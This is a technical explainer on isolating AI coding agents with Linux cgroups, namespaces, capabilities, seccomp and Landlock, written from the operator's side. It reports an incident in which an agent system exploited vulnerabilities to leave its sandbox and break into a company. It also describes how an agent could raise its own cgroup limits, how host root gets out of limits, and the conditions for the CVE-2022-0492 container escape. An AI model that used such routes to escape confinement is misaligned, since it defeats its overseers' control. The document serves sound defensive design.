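# Sandboxing AI agents with Linux user namespaces, cgroups and containers: what each isolates and where escapes occur

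## What an agent sandbox must prevent, and how Linux decides what a process may do

A sandbox for an AI agent is the set of restrictions under which the agent's processes run. The agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, mostly shell commands, that the machine carries out. On Linux the restrictions come from the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, because a program can reach files, other programs and the network only through it. Confining a program takes several kernel features, each of which restricts one thing. Control groups (cgroups) limit how much of the machine's resources a group of processes can use, namespaces limit what the processes see and where their privileges apply, and filters limit which requests they may make to the kernel. Docker, Podman and similar tools combine these features into containers.

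*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the aim as explicit limits on every component that can execute something: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials unless somebody grants them. The paper adds that a sandbox works only if it covers all the relevant effects. IronClaw, one of the agent systems in the paper, runs a tool in a WebAssembly sandbox when the agent calls it directly, but that sandbox does not cover calls through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents.

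### A coding agent on a developer's machine

A developer works on a Linux laptop under user ID 1000, the number the kernel uses to identify her account. She starts a coding agent and tells it to fix a bug in one repository. The agent reads and edits the source files, installs the packages the build requires, and runs the build and the tests, repeating these steps until the tests pass. It must be able to write to the repository, run compilers and test programs, and connect to a model provider and a package registry. It needs nothing else on the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs.

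The developer wants to protect five things:

- Her other files and keys, among them the SSH keys that log her in to other machines, access tokens, and repositories that have nothing to do with the task.
- Her other processes, such as the editor and the password manager, which the agent should neither stop nor inspect.
- The network, in two directions. The agent should not send her source code or secrets to strangers, and it should not attack other machines from her address.
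- The laptop's memory, processor time and disk space, which one runaway test can exhaust.
- Root on the host. Root is the administrator account, and whoever controls it controls everything else on this list.

The repository is missing from the list because the agent must be able to change it. Prasakis (2026) openly accepts the same risk in *SideKernel*, a preprint about a macOS sandbox in which the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the directory that the user shares with it. The remedy is a copy of the repository that the agent cannot reach, and no kernel setting replaces that copy.

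### Why an agent differs from a web service

A web service runs code that its operators wrote or chose in advance, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the service before he can run his own commands and reach the sandbox. A coding agent runs commands as its normal function, so the sandbox is the first obstacle and often the only one. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a preprint on a Linux sandbox that the lead author's company publishes, describes the workload as code that no human has reviewed: commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins. A single task may start installers, test runners and download tools dozens of times a minute, which is too fast for anyone to read the commands.

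An agent may run a harmful command because the model makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory or installing malware that somebody published under a package name the model invented. It may also follow instructions that an outsider hid in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, an attack known as prompt injection. Wang and Zheng consider the danger greatest when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. The developer's agent meets all three conditions when it reads a stranger's bug report while it has access to her keys and the network.

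The model may also work around a restriction to reach its goal. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, left its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He calls the break-in inadvertent on OpenAI's part.

The cause of an agent's harmful action hardly matters for the design of a sandbox. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. This is the right assumption for the developer too, since the kernel receives the same request whether the model deletes a file by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page.

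The agent's needs also change during a task, so a fixed list of permissions fits poorly. Wang and Zheng give the example of a package installation that legitimately uses the network and writes to the project's dependency directory, followed by a test run that should be allowed to do neither. They also argue for network rules at the level of individual web requests, because a rule that permits connections to one address and port permits every service behind that address, including one that an attacker controls.

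Sources disagree about how capable an adversary to assume. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel and leave kernel flaws out of their threat model. The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), on shayon.dev, draws a similar line between shared servers, where the concern is hostile code that attacks the kernel, and laptops, where it is an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused". Prasakis instead puts the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agents in the OpenAI incident searched for vulnerabilities and used them, which is evidence against assuming that an agent is merely careless, at least for the most capable models. But an agent that can read the developer's keys with an ordinary command does not need a kernel flaw, so ordinary permissions come first.

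Many developers run agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey of 68 agent users by Prasakis, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Among the non-users, 60% had never considered it. He recruited respondents through his own network and his university, a third of them worked in security, and most used macOS, so the figures are only a rough indication. Default settings probably contribute to the low use. According to shayon.dev, as of February 2026 Claude Code and Gemini CLI shipped with their sandboxes turned off, while OpenAI's Codex CLI restricted writes to the workspace and disabled network access by default.

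### System calls, user IDs and capabilities

To open a file, a program makes a system call. It places the number of the request and a few arguments in the processor's registers and hands control to the kernel, which either performs the operation or returns an error. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, by shayon.dev's count. To decide on a request, the kernel compares numbers attached to the process, chiefly its user ID, with numbers attached to the requested object. Every process passes its user ID on to the processes it starts, so the agent's commands run under ID 1000, as the developer's editor does. In an ordinary session, the kernel therefore has no basis for telling them apart.

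On traditional Unix systems, a process running as root (user ID 0) bypassed all permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided that power into separate privileges called capabilities, which the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists. CAP_KILL lets a process send signals to any other process, CAP_NET_ADMIN lets it change network interfaces and firewalls, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it bypass file permission checks. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, including mounting filesystems, that the manual page calls it "the new root".

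By default, a process that runs a program as root gains every capability except those removed from its bounding set, which limits the capabilities it can gain. The process cannot add a capability back to this set. A process under another user ID normally gains no capabilities. But a process can have user ID 0 and almost no capabilities, or user ID 1000 and one capability. A sandbox must also stop an ordinary user from becoming root through a set-user-ID program such as sudo, which the kernel runs under the ID of the file's owner instead of the caller's.

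### One request, check by check

Suppose one of the agent's commands tries to read /etc/shadow, where Linux stores hashed passwords. Root owns the file, and in this example its permission bits let root read and write it and give everyone else no access. The kernel makes these checks.

1. The system call filter comes first, if the process has one. Seccomp, the kernel feature for such filters, examines the number of the call and the arguments in the registers. The path is not among them, because the register holds only the memory address of the text "/etc/shadow", and a seccomp filter cannot follow an address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains this as a protection: a program could otherwise swap the text between the check and its use. A filter can thus refuse all calls that open files, which would stop the compiler too, but it cannot single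 out this file. If the filter refuses, the kernel never executes the call.

2. Next the kernel looks for the path. The search begins, as the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes it, at the root directory of the calling process, inside that process's mount namespace, which is its own list of mounted filesystems. The kernel looks up "etc" there and then "shadow" within it. If a component does not exist, the call fails with "No such file or directory"; if the process lacks search permission on a directory along the way, it fails with "Permission denied". In a sandbox with its own file tree, /etc/shadow may be absent or may be a different file from the host's. Symbolic links resolve within the same tree, so a link in the repository gives the agent no path to a file that the tree does not contain.

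3. Now the kernel compares owners. A file has three groups of permission bits: one for its owner, one for members of its group and one for everybody else. The kernel uses the first group that fits the process. User 1000 does not own /etc/shadow and, in this case, does not belong to its group, so the bits for everybody else apply, and they do not permit reading.

4. A capability can override that result. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE sets aside the read and write bits, and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH sets aside the bits for reading. Both also make up for missing search permission on the directories in the path. The agent's process holds neither, and the request fails here with "Permission denied". A process that runs as root on the host would pass. Root inside a user namespace, a namespace with its own user IDs, passes only for files whose owner and group its ID maps cover.

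5. Security modules have the last word on requests that have survived so far. One of them, Landlock, allows a process without privileges to restrict its own access, and that of all its later children, to chosen directories. As Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains, a process reaches a file only if every Landlock layer and all the other access controls permit it. Landlock can deny but never grant. Even a root process fails to read /etc/shadow if it runs under a Landlock policy that controls reading and has no rule for /etc.

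The kernel makes these checks when a process opens a file. A process that inherits an open file can keep using it, even if its own directory tree has no path to it. Faulty container runtimes have leaked open files this way.

Without a sandbox, an agent that cannot read /etc/shadow can still read the developer's private SSH key. The path exists, user 1000 owns the file, and the owner may read it, so the kernel opens it without requiring a capability. Ordinary Linux permissions separate users from one another and from root, but they don't protect the developer from programs that run under her own user ID. The kernel also lets a process send signals to others with the same user ID, so the agent can stop her editor.

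The sandbox therefore needs an added restriction to protect the key. It can leave the key out of the agent's file tree, give the agent a different user ID on the host, or apply a Landlock policy that allows access only to the repository and the build tools. If the developer starts the agent through sudo, file ownership and permission bits no longer restrict it, so protecting the key depends entirely on the file tree and the security modules.

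### What each mechanism decides

*Sandbox mechanics*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, sorts the mechanisms by what a job can see, what it can consume and what it may request of the kernel. User namespaces and capabilities also determine how many of root's privileges a process holds and where they apply.

| Mechanism | Question | In the running case | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cgroups | How much may the processes use? | A runaway test reaches a limit on memory, processor time or number of processes | Which files and machines the agent reaches |
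| Mount namespace | Which files are visible? | The tree contains the repository and build tools, without the home directory | Everything that the tree does contain |
| PID (process ID) namespace | Which processes are visible? | The agent cannot name the editor's process, and so cannot signal it | Files and network |
| Network namespace | Which network interfaces are visible? | The agent has no outside connection until somebody adds one | What the agent sends over that connection |
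| User namespace | Where do user IDs and capabilities count? | Root inside the sandbox is an ordinary user outside it | Flaws in kernel code that this inner root can reach |
| Capabilities | Which parts of root's power does a process hold? | The build runs with none | Whatever user ID 1000 may do anyway |
| Seccomp | Which system calls may a process make? | Calls that the build never uses, such as mounting, fail | File paths, and flaws in the permitted calls |
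| Landlock | Which files, ports and other resources may a process reach? | The agent may write to the repository and has no rule for the keys | Anything that the running kernel's version does not cover |

Linux has four other kinds of namespace, which isolate the hostname, certain channels between processes, the view of cgroups, and some clocks. They matter less for the developer's list.

The limits in the last column are easy to overlook when a product advertises "isolation". The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Shayon.dev calls namespaces visibility walls, not security boundaries. That is right about kernel flaws, because every process on the host calls the same kernel code. It is too strong for files, because a process cannot open by name a file that its directory tree lacks, which is the protection the SSH key needs.

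What Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel version. According to Salaün, Landlock added rules for TCP ports in version 4 of its interface, UDP ports in version 10, and capabilities and namespaces in version 12. A tool that relies on any of these rules has to check that the running kernel supports them.

None of the rows is a container, and Linux has no single kernel object of that name. When a patch proposed one, the kernel developer James Bottomley objected in *Re: containers: Implement containers as kernel objects* (2019) that containers were "a collection of cgroups and namespaces", some of which might extend beyond any one container. David Howells replied that he did not feel bound by any earlier agreement on the point. In practice, a container runtime such as runc sets up the parts and starts the first process in them. The word "container" therefore doesn't specify which parts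 are present. For instance, Docker's privileged mode drops the seccomp filter, the capability restrictions and device isolation, but Docker still lists the result as a container.

A sandbox's security depends as much on what the operator passes into it as on its boundary. The slides from UT Austin treat every mounted directory and every socket (a communication endpoint) as a grant of power. Mounting the developer's home directory gives the agent their tokens and SSH keys, so the slides recommend an empty substitute. Internet access lets the agent send data out. The Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker's background service, lets the agent create host-level workloads. That service runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's cgroup, namespaces and filters do not apply to what the service does on the agent's behalf.

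## Limiting resources with cgroups, and why this does not restrain root

On the developer's laptop, cgroups keep a runaway test from taking all the memory. They do not protect her SSH keys, because the kernel does not check cgroups when deciding who may read an ordinary file.

Linux has two versions of cgroups. Version 1 appeared in Linux 2.6.24, according to the *cgroups(7)* manual page. In version 1, each controller, the kernel component that manages one resource, can have its own tree of groups, so a process can belong to one group for memory and an unrelated one for processor time. Version 2, official since Linux 4.5, puts all its controllers in a single tree. A host can run both versions at once if each controller is used in only one of them. The settings below are for version 2.

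### The tree of groups

The cgroup tree appears as directories in a filesystem usually mounted at /sys/fs/cgroup. Creating a directory creates a group, and writing a process ID to the directory's cgroup.procs file moves that process into the group. According to *Control Group v2*, the kernel's own documentation (Heo, 2015), every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. The shell, compiler and tests that an agent starts therefore all belong to the agent's group, as does any background process that outlives its command. Writing "1" to cgroup.kill ends every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that start during the kill, so it is a reliable way to clean up after a task.

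No controller is active until somebody enables it. Each group's cgroup.subtree_control file lists the controllers it applies to its children. If a group called "agents" enables the memory controller, each of its children receives a memory.max file. A group can enable only the controllers its parent has enabled. Except for the root of the tree, a group that divides memory among its children cannot hold processes itself, because they would compete with the child groups for memory.

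A group's limit applies to the combined usage of everything in its subtree. Suppose "agents" has a memory limit of 28 GiB and one of its children has a limit of 4 GiB, so the child can use at most 4 GiB. If someone raises the child's limit to 64 GiB, the kernel accepts the value, but all the children together are still limited to 28 GiB. A new group's own limits start at "max", meaning no limit, so only the limits above it apply.

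### Delegation to an ordinary user

Root owns the cgroup tree, so an ordinary user cannot create groups in it by default. Root can delegate part of the tree by giving the user write access to a directory and to its `cgroup.procs`, `cgroup.threads` and `cgroup.subtree_control` files. The user can then create subgroups and divide the resources among them. Root keeps control of the delegated directory's limit files, such as `memory.max`, because they set how much of the parent group's resources the delegated group can use. A rootless container tool, which an ordinary user runs without root on the host, needs a delegated group before it can set limits.

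To move a process to another cgroup, a non-root user needs write access to the cgroup.procs files of both the destination and the nearest common ancestor of the old and new groups. If root delegates two separate groups to the developer, she can move processes around within each group but not from one to the other, because root still owns their common ancestor.

These rules separate users from one another, but the agent runs under the developer's user ID. When she creates a group for it inside her delegated directory, she owns the new group's files, including memory.max, so any process with her user ID, 1000, can write to them. An agent that can reach the cgroup filesystem can therefore raise its own limits as far as the delegated directory allows, or move itself to a neighbouring group. She can prevent this by having root set the limits on the delegated directory itself, or by making the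 cgroup filesystem absent or read-only inside the sandbox.

### Limits for the coding agent

The developer gives the agent's group four limits:

| Setting | Meaning | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| memory.max = 4 GiB (4,294,967,296 bytes) | Memory of all processes in the group together, including cached file data | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process in the group |
| memory.swap.max = 0 | No program data from the group goes to swap space on disk | The data stays in memory and counts towards the 4 GiB |
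| cpu.max = "200000 100000" | 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds | The group's processes wait for the next period |
| pids.max = 256 | 256 processes and threads | Starting another one fails with the error EAGAIN |

Cached file data counts towards memory.max, but the kernel can discard it, so a large build can approach a 4 GiB limit without being in danger. Once the kernel can free no more memory, it starts the out-of-memory killer, which kills a process inside the group. The editor, which runs outside the group, is safe, but the kernel may kill the agent program instead of the test that used up the memory. Setting memory.oom.group to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group together, which suits a batch job better than an agent halfway through a task.

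Swap is unlimited by default, so without a swap limit the group could fill 4 GiB of memory and then several more of swap, slowing the laptop as it moved data to and from the disk. Cgroups also offer a softer limit, memory.high, above which the kernel slows the processes down and reclaims their memory but does not start the out-of-memory killer. Heo recommends memory.high where an outside program monitors the group and can step in. Without such a program, a build that needs more memory than the limit runs very slowly.

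The two numbers in cpu.max allow the group 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period. This is as much as two processors supply, but the group may use it on any number of processors. Eight busy compiler threads on eight processors use it up in 25 milliseconds and then wait for the remaining 75. The build takes longer, but no command fails. The limit does not apply to processes under real-time scheduling.

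pids.max limits threads as well as processes, so a test runner with eight workers of 20 threads each already uses 160 of the 256. The limit mainly guards against fork bombs, programs that endlessly start copies of themselves and can exhaust the kernel's process IDs before reaching any memory limit. It applies only when processes are created, so moving existing processes into the group can push the count above 256.

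No cgroup controller limits how much disk space a group uses. The io.max setting limits only the rate of reading and writing, so an agent that writes build output all night can still fill the disk. To cap disk space, the developer needs a filesystem quota or a fixed-size volume. Files in a tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem, do count towards memory.max.

### How many sandboxes fit on one host

A host with 32 GiB of memory that keeps 4 GiB for itself has room for (32 − 4) / 4 = 7 sandboxes if all of them must be able to reach their 4 GiB limits at the same time. Together they may use the time of 14 processors and run 7 × 256 = 1,792 processes and threads. On a host with only eight processors, seven busy builds compete for processor time, which slows them down but doesn't break anything.

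A memory limit does not reserve memory, and the kernel lets the limits of child groups add up to more than the memory available to their parent. An operator can therefore start 14 sandboxes with limits of 4 GiB each, a total of 56 GiB, if they rarely peak together. The operator should put them all under one parent group with a memory.max of 28 GiB, so that if too many peak at once, the kernel kills processes only inside that group. One agent's test run may still cause the kernel to kill another agent's process.

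### What agents use in practice

How far an operator can over-commit memory depends on how agents use it. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the coding agent Claude Code on software tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. Each task ran in its own Podman container, without resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the same machine, and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the agent reached over the network. They recorded memory and processor use once a second during all 144 runs.

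The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, and most of the variation came from the commands it started. A test run or package installation typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. Across tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, although it briefly exceeded 175%. The paper concludes that memory, not processor time, determines how many agents fit on a machine.

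The paper's most prominent figure, a ratio of 15.4 between peak and average memory, comes from its most extreme task, in a medical imaging library, which peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. Even that peak would have fitted within the developer's limit of 4 GiB (about 4,295 MB), with little to spare, but one measurement a second can miss a shorter, higher peak. The projects the paper names are Python libraries and tools, and a large C++ build may need more.

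Predicting an agent's resource needs from earlier runs worked poorly. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. The number of conversation rounds was almost unrelated to peak memory. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent repeated the same test command at least three times in a row. Memory sometimes accumulated over these repetitions, by up to 502 MB, so a limit that is enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one.

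The paper argues that a fixed limit wastes over 90% of the allocated memory if set at the peak, and causes kills that destroy the agent's accumulated context if set near the average. The waste arises only if the operator reserves the full limit for every sandbox. With 14 sandboxes on the 32 GiB host, six can reach 4 GiB at the same time while the other eight idle at 185 MB, and the total stays below 28 GiB. Since most bursts are short, 14 is a reasonable starting point for ordinary Python projects, though the paper did not measure how often different agents' peaks coincide.

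The paper proposes running each shell command in its own temporary child cgroup, so that the kernel can kill the command without killing the agent. The system then adds the command's memory use to its error output so that the agent can try a smaller run. When memory runs short, the system slows or freezes low-priority commands before it kills any. The paper tests a prototype by replaying the recorded memory use of three runs, at 50 times the original speed, on a machine that offered 1,100 MB for a combined demand of about 1,233 MB. Without the prototype, the kernel killed one of the three processes; with it, all three finished. The test involved no live agents, and the prototype depends on kernel patches that were still under review.

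The developer can adopt the most useful part on a standard kernel. She puts the agent program in one child group and its commands in another, and limits the commands to 3.5 GiB of the overall 4 GiB of memory. If a test exceeds this limit, the kernel kills the test, and the agent keeps running.

### A limited process can still become root

All these limits cap how much of a resource processes can use. A process's privileges come from its user ID and capabilities, which the kernel stores separately, so a process can gain privileges without leaving its cgroup or exceeding any limit.

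An agent would ordinarily become root through a set-user-ID program such as sudo or su. When the agent starts one, the kernel checks the file's owner and mode, its filesystem's mount options, and restrictions on the calling process, such as the no_new_privs flag, which blocks this kind of privilege gain. It does not check the process's cgroup. The program then runs with user ID 0 in the same cgroup, under the same 4 GiB limit. On a laptop where the developer has set up sudo to work without a password, the agent can become root just by running sudo.

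Kernel flaws can let users become root through the same programs without a password or permission to use sudo. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an unprivileged user become root by altering the in-memory copy of a program such as su. The researchers' exploit was 732 bytes of Python, so no memory or processor limit high enough to let a compiler run would have stopped it.

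### Host root can change its limits or leave the group

A process running as root on the host keeps all its capabilities when placed in a cgroup. Even if the cgroup limits it to 64 MB of memory and a tenth of a processor, it can still read the developer's keys, stop her password manager or load code into the kernel, because none of these needs much memory or processor time.

A host root process can also remove the limits. The two conditions for moving a process, which confine an ordinary user to her delegated part of the tree, apply only to writers whose effective user ID is not root. If the cgroup filesystem is writable, a host root process can set memory.max to "max" for its own group and every group above it, or write its process ID into the cgroup.procs file of a group without limits. A read-only mount prevents this only if the process lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which would let it mount the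 cgroup filesystem again with write access. A cgroup namespace hides the groups above the sandbox's own, but root with full capabilities on the host can get around that too. Such a process may not need to leave its group, because it can use the system's service manager to start a program in a different one.

Limits on root processes are still useful against accidents. A build that leaks memory while running as root is killed when it reaches its 4 GiB limit, because it doesn't try to change that limit. An attacker with root on the host will try to raise or remove the limit, so the sandbox has to keep the agent from becoming host root.

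### The exception: access to devices

Cgroups restrict privileges only in the use of device files. Linux represents hardware such as disks as files, and a process that opens the file for a whole disk can read or overwrite everything on it, whatever the permissions of the files stored there. Root can normally open a disk's device file, or create a new one if it has the right capability.

In version 1, the "devices" controller decides which processes may create device files and which may open them for reading or writing. Version 2 has no settings file for this, so an administrator or container runtime attaches a BPF program to the cgroup, as Heo describes. A BPF program is a small program that the kernel checks and runs itself. Each time a process tries to use a device file, the kernel passes the program the kind of access and the numbers that identify the device. If the program returns 0,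 the attempt fails with a permission error, even for root.

For a container whose root user is also root on the host, the device filter is a real boundary. It can block access to the disk while allowing harmless devices such as /dev/null. It does not restrict access to files in the container's directory tree, signals to other processes, network access or any capability unrelated to devices, and it does not prevent misuse of the devices it allows. Root can also bypass the filter by moving to a cgroup without it, if root has write access to the cgroup filesystem. The developer's agent gains less from the filter, because ordinary file permissions already keep user 1000 away from the raw disk, but the filter could still deny the agent devices that her account may open, such as a webcam.

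### CVE-2022-0492: an escape through the cgroup interface

In version 1, the cgroup filesystem could provide a way out of a container. Each tree has a file at the top called release_agent, which can hold the path of a program. When a group in the tree becomes empty and has notification turned on, the kernel starts that program to clean up. The program runs outside any container, as root with all capabilities on the host. Anyone who can write to release_agent can therefore choose a program that runs with full control of the machine.

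The kernel failed to check whether the writer had that level of privilege. Only ordinary file permissions protected the file, according to *New Linux Vulnerability CVE-2022-0492 Affecting Cgroups* (Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks, 2022). Root owned the file, so a process needed user ID 0 or the capability to bypass file permissions to write to it. That was enough protection when user ID 0 meant control of the machine anyway. But root in a container often has only a few capabilities, or has capabilities that count only inside a user namespace, and the missing check gave such a process a way to obtain the rest.

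The fix adds the check because the kernel starts the release agent with a full set of capabilities, so setting it should require capabilities too (Biederman, 2022, *cgroup-v1*). Sable (2022), in *CVE-2022-0492*, which disclosed the flaw on 4 February 2022, stated that the writer now needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace, the one that exists at boot. The code in Android's *UPSTREAM*, a copy of the patch for Android kernels, checks the user namespace of the process that opened the file, so being root in one's own namespace is no longer enough. The patch entered the main kernel in version 5.17-rc3. Biederman marked it for all stable kernels since 2.6.24, the release that introduced cgroups, and the maintainers sent out the patch for version 5.15 on the day of the disclosure.

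Most containers were safe even on an unpatched kernel. Runtimes mount the cgroup filesystem read-only, so a container needed a writable mount of its own, and the usual defaults prevent that. Unit 42 lists five conditions for an escape, all of which had to hold:

| Condition for the escape | Setting that rules it out |
|---|---|
| The container runs as root, or without no_new_privs | A user other than root, together with no_new_privs |
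| Neither AppArmor nor SELinux, two security modules with rules set by the administrator, confines it | Either module, since both prevent the mount |
| It has no seccomp filter | The default filter, which refuses the call that creates a new user namespace |
| The host lets unprivileged processes create user namespaces | A host setting that forbids it |
| It sits in the top group of at least one version 1 tree | A child group in every version 1 tree |

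The last condition was less unusual than it sounds. In Unit 42's test, Docker put the container in a child group for memory but left it in the top group of the controller for RDMA, a kind of fast networking. An operator who turned off seccomp and AppArmor to fix a failing build could therefore have met all five conditions without noticing.

Attackers are still exploiting the flaw. CISA (2026), the United States government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 June 2026. Three days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) that attackers were using it to escape from containers on unpatched kernels with cgroup version 1 enabled. The two cgroup versions can coexist, so a host with version 2 may also have version 1 enabled. The boot parameter `cgroup_no_v1=` disables chosen controllers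 in version 1, but patching the kernel is the dependable remedy.

Version 2 has no release_agent file. Instead, each group has a cgroup.events file, whose "populated" field changes from 1 to 0 when the last process in the group and its subgroups exits. The Linux Programmer's Manual explains that this lets one process watch many groups, where version 1 had to start a new process for every notification, and lets the watcher run inside a container. The change also removed the mechanism exploited in CVE-2022-0492, because the kernel no longer starts a program when a group becomes empty, and the watching process cleans up with the privileges it already has.

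## Choosing what the sandbox can see: mount, process and network namespaces

A mount namespace can hide the developer's SSH keys from the agent, whereas cgroups leave them readable. Linux builds its file tree from mounts, each of which attaches all or part of a filesystem at a directory.

A new mount namespace does not hide any files by itself. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, the kernel gives it a copy of the mount list of the process that created it, so the agent starts with the same /home, /etc and /proc as that process. The files themselves are not copied, so deleting one inside the new namespace deletes it on the host. A sandbox tool can change the new list without changing the host's, and to hide files it has to build a different directory tree before it starts the agent.

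### Rebuilding the file tree

A sandboxing tool can keep the host's file tree and cover the private parts, for example by mounting an empty directory over /home. Anything the developer forgets to cover stays visible, such as a backup disk under /mnt or a token that some program left in /tmp. The tool can instead start with an empty tree and attach only what the task needs. Bubblewrap, a small sandboxing program that needs no root on the host, works this way. Its *README.md* describes a root directory in a tmpfs that is invisible from the host and disappears when the last process exits. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the program creates only a mount namespace by default, and the user has to request process and network namespaces. It also needs a user namespace if an ordinary user runs it.

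For an agent, it is safer to start with an empty filesystem and add the directories it needs than to start with the host's filesystem and hide the sensitive ones. If the developer forgets to add a directory, they will notice when the build fails, but forgetting to hide one causes no error.

The source code of runc, Docker's container runtime, shows the order of the work:

1. Stop mount changes from spreading. On most distributions a mount or unmount in one namespace repeats itself in the others. Runc first changes every mount in the new namespace so that nothing the sandbox does to its list reaches the host.

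2. Assemble the new root. The tool binds the prepared directory onto itself, because the later switch works only with a mount point. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second place in the tree. The tool then binds /usr read-only and the repository writable, and adds an empty /tmp, a small /dev and a new /proc. Making a bind mount read-only takes two operations, since the first keeps the old mount options and only a second call changes them. Runc also checks that every destination lies inside the new root, because a symbolic link among the container's files could otherwise redirect a mount.

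3. Switch roots. The system call pivot_root turns the new directory into the root mount and moves the old root to a directory at or below it. Any process in the namespace whose root or working directory was the old root directory moves along. The caller needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the mount namespace, according to the Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)*. The call fails if the parent mount of either root is shared, so the switch can never spread to another namespace.

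4. Detach the old root. Until this step the host's whole tree is still in the namespace. The tool unmounts it together with everything mounted below it, and ~/.ssh is then out of reach. The tool must also close any host directory that it still has open, because detaching a mount does not close open files.

Suppose the developer's home directory is /home/dev. Her agent's tree could then look like this:

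| Path | Before (host) | After (sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| /home/dev/project | The repository | The same files, writable |
| /home/dev/.ssh | Her private keys | Absent |
| /usr | Compilers and libraries | The same files, read-only |
| /etc | All system configuration, including /etc/shadow | A few files, such as a short user list and the certificates for HTTPS |
| /tmp | Temporary files of every program | A new, empty tmpfs |
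| /dev | All hardware | Harmless devices such as /dev/null and /dev/random |
| /proc | Every process on the laptop | The sandbox's own processes, with some entries covered |
| /sys | Hardware and kernel settings | Absent, or read-only with some entries covered |
| /run | Sockets of system and desktop services | Empty |

If the agent tries to open her private key, the path lookup now fails before the kernel checks who owns the file, so it no longer matters that the agent runs under her user ID.

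### Why chroot alone is weaker

The older system call chroot also changes the directory where path lookups begin. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, it "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else". It leaves the host's mounts in the process's mount list and doesn't change the working directory or open files, so a process whose working directory is still outside the new root can climb from there to the rest of the host. A process with the CAP_SYS_CHROOT capability can put itself in that position. An unprivileged process can also escape if someone on the host moves its working directory out of the chroot directory.

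An ordinary process that starts in the right directory with no stray open files may never meet these conditions. But the agent's sandbox would then depend on the tool handling every detail correctly and on nobody moving a folder. Once the tool calls pivot_root and detaches the old root, the host's root mount is no longer in the namespace, so a process can't climb into it.

### Shared, slave and private mounts

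Mount namespaces originally kept their lists fully separate, which proved inconvenient. Somebody who inserted an optical disc had to mount it once in each namespace. Linux 2.6.15 therefore introduced propagation, by which the kernel repeats a mount or unmount in other namespaces. Each mount has a propagation type that governs the changes directly beneath it:

| Type of the sandbox's mount | Host's changes reach the sandbox | Sandbox's changes reach the host |
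|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | Yes |
| Slave | Yes | No |
| Private | No | No |

A fourth type, unbindable, is private and also cannot be the source of a bind mount. The kernel makes many new mounts private by default, but systemd, the service manager on most distributions, switches all of them to shared at boot. If a tool creates a mount namespace and changes nothing else, mounts and unmounts therefore propagate in both directions between the namespace and the host. If the tool then detached the old root, this could unmount the host's own filesystems too. To prevent this, runc sets the old root to slave just before detaching it.

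Either type protects the host. The unshare command, a standard tool for creating namespaces, makes every mount private, but a private copy of a disk's mount stays mounted when the host unmounts the disk. The copy keeps the filesystem in use while programs on the host assume that nobody has it mounted. A comment in runc's source reports trouble with disk management software as a result.

The choice slightly affects what the agent sees later. If the developer plugs in a backup disk, it cannot appear in the rebuilt tree because the tree has no /media directory. But a bind mount made from a slave mount is also a slave, so anything she later mounts inside the repository directory appears in the sandbox. Marking the repository's mount private prevents this.

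### Locked mounts

Every mount namespace belongs to a user namespace. When a process in a new user namespace copies the mount list, the kernel treats the copy as less privileged and applies stricter rules to it. It turns shared mounts into slave mounts, which protects the host even if the tool skipped the first step.

The kernel also locks the copied mounts together, so that a process in the new namespace cannot unmount one of them separately and expose what is underneath. In an example from the Linux man-pages, an administrator hides /etc/shadow by binding /dev/null over it. A process then creates its own user and mount namespaces and tries to remove that mount, but gets an error even though it is root there. It also cannot make a copied read-only mount writable, or clear the options that disable set-user-ID programs or forbid running programs from the mount.

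These rules matter if the sandbox lets the agent create its own namespaces. The agent would be root in such a namespace, and if the mounts weren't locked, it could remove the ones the sandbox tool had placed over files and directories to hide them.

A process can still mount something on top of a locked mount, which hides more without revealing anything. It can also unmount a whole locked tree at once, as Biederman pointed out in 2021 when he reviewed a draft of the manual page. An unprivileged tool needs to do this to detach the host's tree.

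Mount locks cover only the mounts that a namespace received from a more privileged one. Any process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN over a mount namespace can remove mounts made inside it. A rootless tool that builds the agent's mount tree in the sandbox's own namespaces therefore has to drop that capability before starting the agent.
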